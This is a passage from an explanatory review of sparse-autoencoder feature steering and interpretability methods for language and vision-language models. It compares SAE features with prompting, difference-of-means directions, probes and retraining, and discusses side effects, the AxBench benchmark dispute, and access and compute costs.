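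The scores would also show a mixture of the two causes. For example, a man's score of −0.3 would mean that gender contributes 0.8. The stereotype would remain after the apparent correction. With the badge raised to 3, the model gives the right answer for both people, but under the second explanation their scores still differ by 2. The model could easily give the wrong answer again for a woman whose photograph contains another cue for nursing.

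### Better features and group tests

Some of these problems come from the choice of features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* points out that two halves of a split concept can have similar effects but very different statistical scores, so a list of the highest scores may include only one. Its method adds features whose directions are close to those already selected, giving less weight to less similar ones. Across four existing selection methods, two text models and three tasks, it improved the average success rate in all 24 comparisons, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points and the largest was 4.5. The method can recover part of a split concept, but these success rates measure how well the steering works, not whether the selected features caused an earlier error.

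Another response is to train better SAEs. Many different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so two training runs from different random starting points can produce different features. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, narrow the choice by assuming that a concept shared by images and text should be about equally strong in both. They add a small term to the training that rewards an image and its caption for activating the same features:

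$$L=L_{\text{SAE}}-\frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} z_i^{\text{image}}\cdot z_i^{\text{text}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of pairs in a batch, $z$ is the list of feature strengths, scaled to length 1, and $\beta$ is about 0.0001. On artificial data with known features, adding the term improved the SAE's accuracy at identifying when each feature was active, from 0.29 to 0.52, if the assumption held. The term made no difference if the assumption didn't hold, so it doesn't seem to create shared concepts where none exist.

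On six real models, including CLIP and SigLIP, the aligned SAEs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones and scored better on measures of shared image and text concepts. One of these measures rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 in five of the models. The increase of more than tenfold that Dhimoïla and colleagues report holds only for the smaller CLIP model. The method could help diagnose errors that involve both a word and an image. But 0.52 is still far from full recovery, even under ideal conditions, and a more faithful feature can offset an error just as easily. A simple test of stability is to repeat the diagnosis with a second SAE trained from a different starting point.

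Testing features in groups addresses splitting most directly. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features of Qwen3-1.7B linked to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three at the same setting replaced content with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 answers. Suppressing five other groups of three, matched for size, produced no such codes in 360 answers, although it often damaged the text in other ways.

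However, suppressing several features also moves the activation further. Three equal steps at right angles move it √3, or about 1.73, times as far as one step. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed a single feature about as far as the group, the codes appeared in 1 of 90 answers, which suggests a real group effect but isn't conclusive. In Llama 3.1 8B, the group damaged 5 of 24 answers and a single feature pushed equally far damaged 3 of 24. A fair test therefore compares the group with single features and with random groups at the same total distance. If only the full group changes the answer, testing smaller combinations shows whether every member is necessary.

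## Side effects, and how steering compares with simpler methods

Some side effects of steering are easy to notice, such as meaningless codes in a recipe, but nobody will notice a change in a model's opinions about immigration unless they test for it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure such off-target effects systematically. All its tests used text, although the model, Claude 3 Sonnet, also accepts images.

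### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's researchers chose 29 of the roughly 34 million features in an SAE. Most concerned social bias or politics, but the list also included Asian food and American history. To steer the model with a feature, they added a multiple of its direction to the activations on both the question and the answer. They then ran the same tests on the steered model for each feature. Two tests measured knowledge, and BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions, measured nine kinds of social bias. The researchers used another set of questions to measure the model's opinions on abortion and immigration.

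*Evaluating Feature Steering* tested 29 features at strengths from −20 to 20. For all of them, the model kept most of its knowledge between −5 and 5 and lost it quickly outside that range. Since the features had little in common, the damage probably depends more on the size of the change than on the concept. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example with a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model offered versions with "he" and "she". At a strength of 5, it wrote only "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, it ignored the request and wrote about women in elementary teaching.

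Raising this feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias on BBQ by 10% and age bias by 13%. These seem to be percentage points, since the study describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a 25% decrease. Anthropic suggests that strengthening the feature made the model overemphasise gender, and notes that a feature's label gives its topic but not the direction of its effect. Neither point explains why age bias rose more than gender bias.

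The political questions gave a similar result. A feature for anti-abortion views raised anti-abortion answers by 50 points, as expected, but it also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. The feature chosen for immigration changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. Its full label is about immigrants taking jobs from native workers, which is narrower than immigration in general. Anti-abortion and anti-immigration views also often go together in American politics, so the anti-abortion feature may represent a broader political outlook. Consistent with this, a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered anti-abortion answers by 47 points and anti-immigration answers by about 25.

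Two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, lowered bias in all nine BBQ categories. Setting the multiple-perspectives feature to a steering strength of 5 reduced age bias by 17%, disability bias by 7% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without making the answers less accurate. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy. Anthropic considers these results promising, but reports no comparison with steering in random directions. Such a comparison would help interpret results like that of a separate political neutrality feature, which raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic interprets 50% as neutral, but a model that picked at random between two options would also score 50%.

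Side effects aren't peculiar to steering. Durmus's appendix also tests instructions that tell the model which opinion to hold, with five for each topic, from strongly in favour to strongly against. The table shows how far each approach moved the answers between its two most extreme results:

| Intervention | Change on its own topic | Change on the other topic |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature | 50 points | 22 points |
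| Instructions about abortion | 70 points | 35 points |
| Instructions about immigration | 51 points | 22 points |

In each case, the side effect was half the size of the main effect or slightly less. The instructions could be erratic too. The share of immigration answers that were anti-immigration was 16% with the instruction that generally supported abortion rights and 41% with the one that strongly supported them.

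Other models may have no range of strengths at which steering works without harming their abilities. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) reports that strengthening a single refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small text model, lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 68.8% to 58.6% at the setting the researchers considered balanced, and to 36.0% at a slightly higher one. The model refused none of these questions, and the researchers had added the SAE's error back, so neither refusals nor poor reconstruction can explain the loss. A written instruction to consider safety left accuracy at 68.0%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

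A steering setting that passes a few such tests can still damage abilities they don't cover, as *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found in its secondary evaluations.

### Predicting side effects

Nobody can test thousands of features against every ability. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which features would steer cleanly, using 300 features in each of four text models. Duan added each feature's direction to the last word of many short texts and measured two things. Stability is how similar the change in the next-word scores was from one text to another. Collateral is:

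$$\text{collateral}=\frac{C}{E+\varepsilon}$$

$C$ is the average number of features in a later layer that changed by more than 0.05, $E$ is the size of the change in the next-word scores, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a feature changes 20 others and shifts the scores by 10, its collateral is about 2. Without dividing by $E$, a feature could seem to have few side effects just because it had almost no effect at all.

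The predictions used properties that one can compute without steering the feature. These included how close its direction lies to those of other features, which features are active alongside it, and how directly it promotes particular words. Duan ranked new features by these predictions and compared the ones predicted to be clean with the ones predicted to be messy:

| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral, clean and messy |
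|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 and 0.281 |

The method worked to some extent in every model, but only GPT-2 improved on both measures. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had about a quarter less collateral, while in Gemma the reduction was only 4%. The most useful predictor of collateral was how crowded the feature's neighbourhood was in GPT-2, and the feature's direct effect on words in Pythia and Llama. Anyone using a new model therefore has to steer a few hundred of its features first to refit the predictions. Even switching to a wider SAE for the same Llama model changed the result, and choosing features by their predictions then improved only stability.

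Collateral also includes changes inside the model, which may not affect its answer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured behaviour directly. They steered three models towards behaviours such as thoroughness and had another model rate the answers for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. They didn't use SAE features, and all their prompts were text. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points.

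Many of these effects were lopsided. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. The similarity between two directions is the same both ways, so it can't account for this difference when used to predict side effects. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation. A bird feature could therefore affect answers about water even if it is nearly at right angles to a water feature.

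Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by learning from unsteered text how a change in one layer affects later layers. When they flagged a side effect as likely to be large, they correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. The size of a side effect depended mostly on the behaviour affected, so some behaviours change under many kinds of steering. A change in one of these behaviours is therefore weak evidence about any particular feature.

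### The dispute over AxBench

Whether SAE features steer better than simpler methods has been in dispute since January 2025, when Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared them on text models. Each method had to work a given concept into the answer to an unrelated request. Another language model rated the result from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the request and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean:

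$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}}+\frac{1}{\text{request}}+\frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. In one example, a model steered with an alcohol feature was asked to translate "good evening" into French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. This answer received ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5.

Prompting was by far the best method. LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights, scored well below it. SAE features scored far lower than LoRA but higher than linear probes, which steer along the direction a simple classifier uses to recognise a concept. Difference-of-means directions, which point from the average activation without a concept to the average with it, beat SAE features at both steering and detecting concepts in text.

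However, the benchmark chose its SAE features by their published labels, which describe when a feature is active. Wu and colleagues themselves cautioned that the quality of these labels matters. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many of the features only detect words in the input and can't produce the concept. When they strongly amplified a feature that was active on the word "primary", the model just repeated "school". To find features that work in the output, they amplified each one after the neutral opening "In my experience," and checked whether its associated words became more likely. These were the scores on Gemma 2 9B:

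| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. But their features already scored higher than those in AxBench before filtering, and filtering them raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The filter also drops every concept whose feature fails the check, while the AxBench methods were applied to all 500 concepts.

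*From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model choose features based on both what activates them and how they affect the output. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, this scored 23.2% higher than using no filter and 30.5% higher than Arad and colleagues' filter, which implies that their filter did slightly worse than no filter on that model.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced the published labels with tags users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each feature, they counted how often it was active in each post, checked how well these counts matched each tag, and kept up to 50 of the best feature-tag pairs per forum. For several forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting was still better.

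To see where the improvement came from, they also tested 100 random features with the published labels. These scored about as badly as in AxBench, so the new selection and labels probably account for much of the difference. The checked features introduced the right concept nearly as often as prompting did, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following the request, which steering tends to damage. Setting a separate strength for each feature may also have helped, but the two papers describe AxBench's method of choosing strengths differently, so it isn't clear how much.

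AxBench tested whether someone who needs a particular concept can look up a labelled feature and steer with it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen first looked for concepts that the SAE represented well, then tested those. Their tags were also simpler than many AxBench concepts, which improved the results for both steering and prompting. Finding the features required labelled data, although one of the main attractions of an SAE is that it doesn't need any. Their success may not carry over to other models, as the same procedure failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

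A good AxBench score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to be useful in debugging. Telling a model to mention baseball works very well, but it doesn't explain why a model mentioned baseball unprompted. Selecting features for their effect on words can even make debugging harder, because Arad and colleagues found such features mainly in the last third of the model, and a VLM's mistake may start much earlier, with a feature that detects something in the picture.

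### Comparisons on pictures

How the methods rank also depends on the task. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports results from Gurgurov and colleagues, who made Llama 3.1 8B answer in 32 languages. A difference-of-means direction scored 84.5 out of 100, an English instruction 67.7 and a linear probe 48.6. A difference of means computed from SAE features instead of raw activations scored 42.3, but at a different layer, so the SAE may not be the reason for the lower score.

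Gan and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons on VLMs. Besides SAE features, they tested difference-of-means directions, which they call mean shift, and the best of 30 prompts. All the steering directions came from text. These are the accuracies on questions about spatial relations, with the best choice of tokens for each steering method:

| Model | Unmodified | Best prompt | SAE features | Difference of means |
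|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 79.3% | 77.3% | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3 8B | 73.3% | 75.3% | 78.0% | 80.7% |

Prompting was clearly the best method on AxBench, but it made both PaliGemma models worse. An instruction can get a model to mention baseball, but telling it to look carefully doesn't make it better at telling left from right. Difference of means did best in all three models, but if the test has about 150 questions, its lead over SAE features is only two to six correct answers. On counting questions, the best results for the two methods differed by no more than two answers. These results give no reason to train an SAE just to improve accuracy.

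### What a debugger could use instead

The simpler methods differ in what they need and in how much they can explain:

| Method | What it needs | What it explains | As a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | Only the model's answers | Whether the wording affects the error | Cheap, but may not hold for other questions |
| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | Whether the information is present | None, unless used for steering |
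| Difference of means | Activations and two groups of examples | Whether the groups' overall difference affects the answer | Often as good as SAE features or better |
| Retraining | The weights, suitable data and compute | Little by itself | The most lasting, if the data is right |
| SAE features | Activations, a trained SAE and checked labels | Which of many concepts contributes | Uneven, with side effects |

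Rewording the prompt should usually come first. Changing "hand" to "a hand with a mitten" was enough to suggest why LLaVA was wrong about the cup, and anyone could have tried it. Anyone can also edit the picture, which tests visual causes. Both methods require guessing the cause, and neither shows where in the model the error arises.

A linear probe can show whether the vision encoder's output contains the colour of the banana, but not whether the language model uses it. Steering with a probe's direction never worked better than steering with the difference of means in Gan and colleagues' tests of spatial relations on the two smaller models.

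The difference of means is closely related to SAE features. Since each activation is a sum of features, the difference between two groups of pictures is too:

$$\bar x_A-\bar x_B=\sum_j\left(\bar f_{j,A}-\bar f_{j,B}\right)d_j+\left(\bar\varepsilon_A-\bar\varepsilon_B\right)$$

The bars stand for averages over groups $A$ and $B$. In the earlier water example, the difference-of-means direction would consist mostly of the water surface (1.60) and the duck bill (0.80). If steering along it makes the model answer "waterbird", the cause could be the water, the bill or both. SAE features can separate the two, which matters more for a diagnosis than a few points of accuracy. But the formula also contains the SAE's error, so the difference of means can include a concept that the SAE's features don't capture, and it makes sense to test both the whole direction and the individual features. If the whole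 direction changes the answer and no set of features does, the SAE may lack the relevant concept.

Retraining can remove an error without anyone learning what caused it. To test an explanation, the developer can change one thing in the data, such as the share of turtles shown on beaches, and check whether the error disappears. Some methods train only a small addition to the model. CLIP-UP, which Hasanov and colleagues discuss, teaches a VLM to decline unanswerable questions by adding a signal from CLIP about whether the picture and text match. Removing directions computed from captions, or switching off word-reading attention heads, requires no retraining, but someone has to suspect the cause first.

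SAE features are most useful when nobody knows what is causing a failure or bias. A list of active features can suggest a cause that no one would have thought to label or mention in a prompt, and a simpler method can then test that cause.

### Access and cost

Every method except rewording the prompt and editing the picture requires access to the model's activations. Anthropic could steer Claude because it owns the model, but its customers can't read or change the activations through an ordinary chat interface. An outside researcher who suspects a commercial VLM of bias has to rely on its answers or study an open model that might behave differently. Anyone with the access to turn a biased feature down can also turn it up and make the bias worse.

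An SAE is also specific to one layer of one model. Gan and colleagues point out that training one for each takes a lot of compute, and relying on existing SAEs limits researchers to the models and layers that others have covered. In the language comparison, for example, SAEs were available for only five layers of the model. Using an existing SAE takes much less compute. For most forums, Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole labelling and steering experiment within a day on a single server. A difference of means requires no SAE training and works at any layer, so it is easier to repeat after each update to a model.

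Most of the evidence comes from CLIP and from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, because researchers can access their internals and often use existing SAEs. Claude 3 Sonnet is the main exception, but it dates from 2024 and Anthropic tested it only on text. Larger models might have cleaner features, or they might spread a concept over more of them. Even among small models, both the best predictor of side effects and the success of steering varied between models, so a developer needs to test each model separately.
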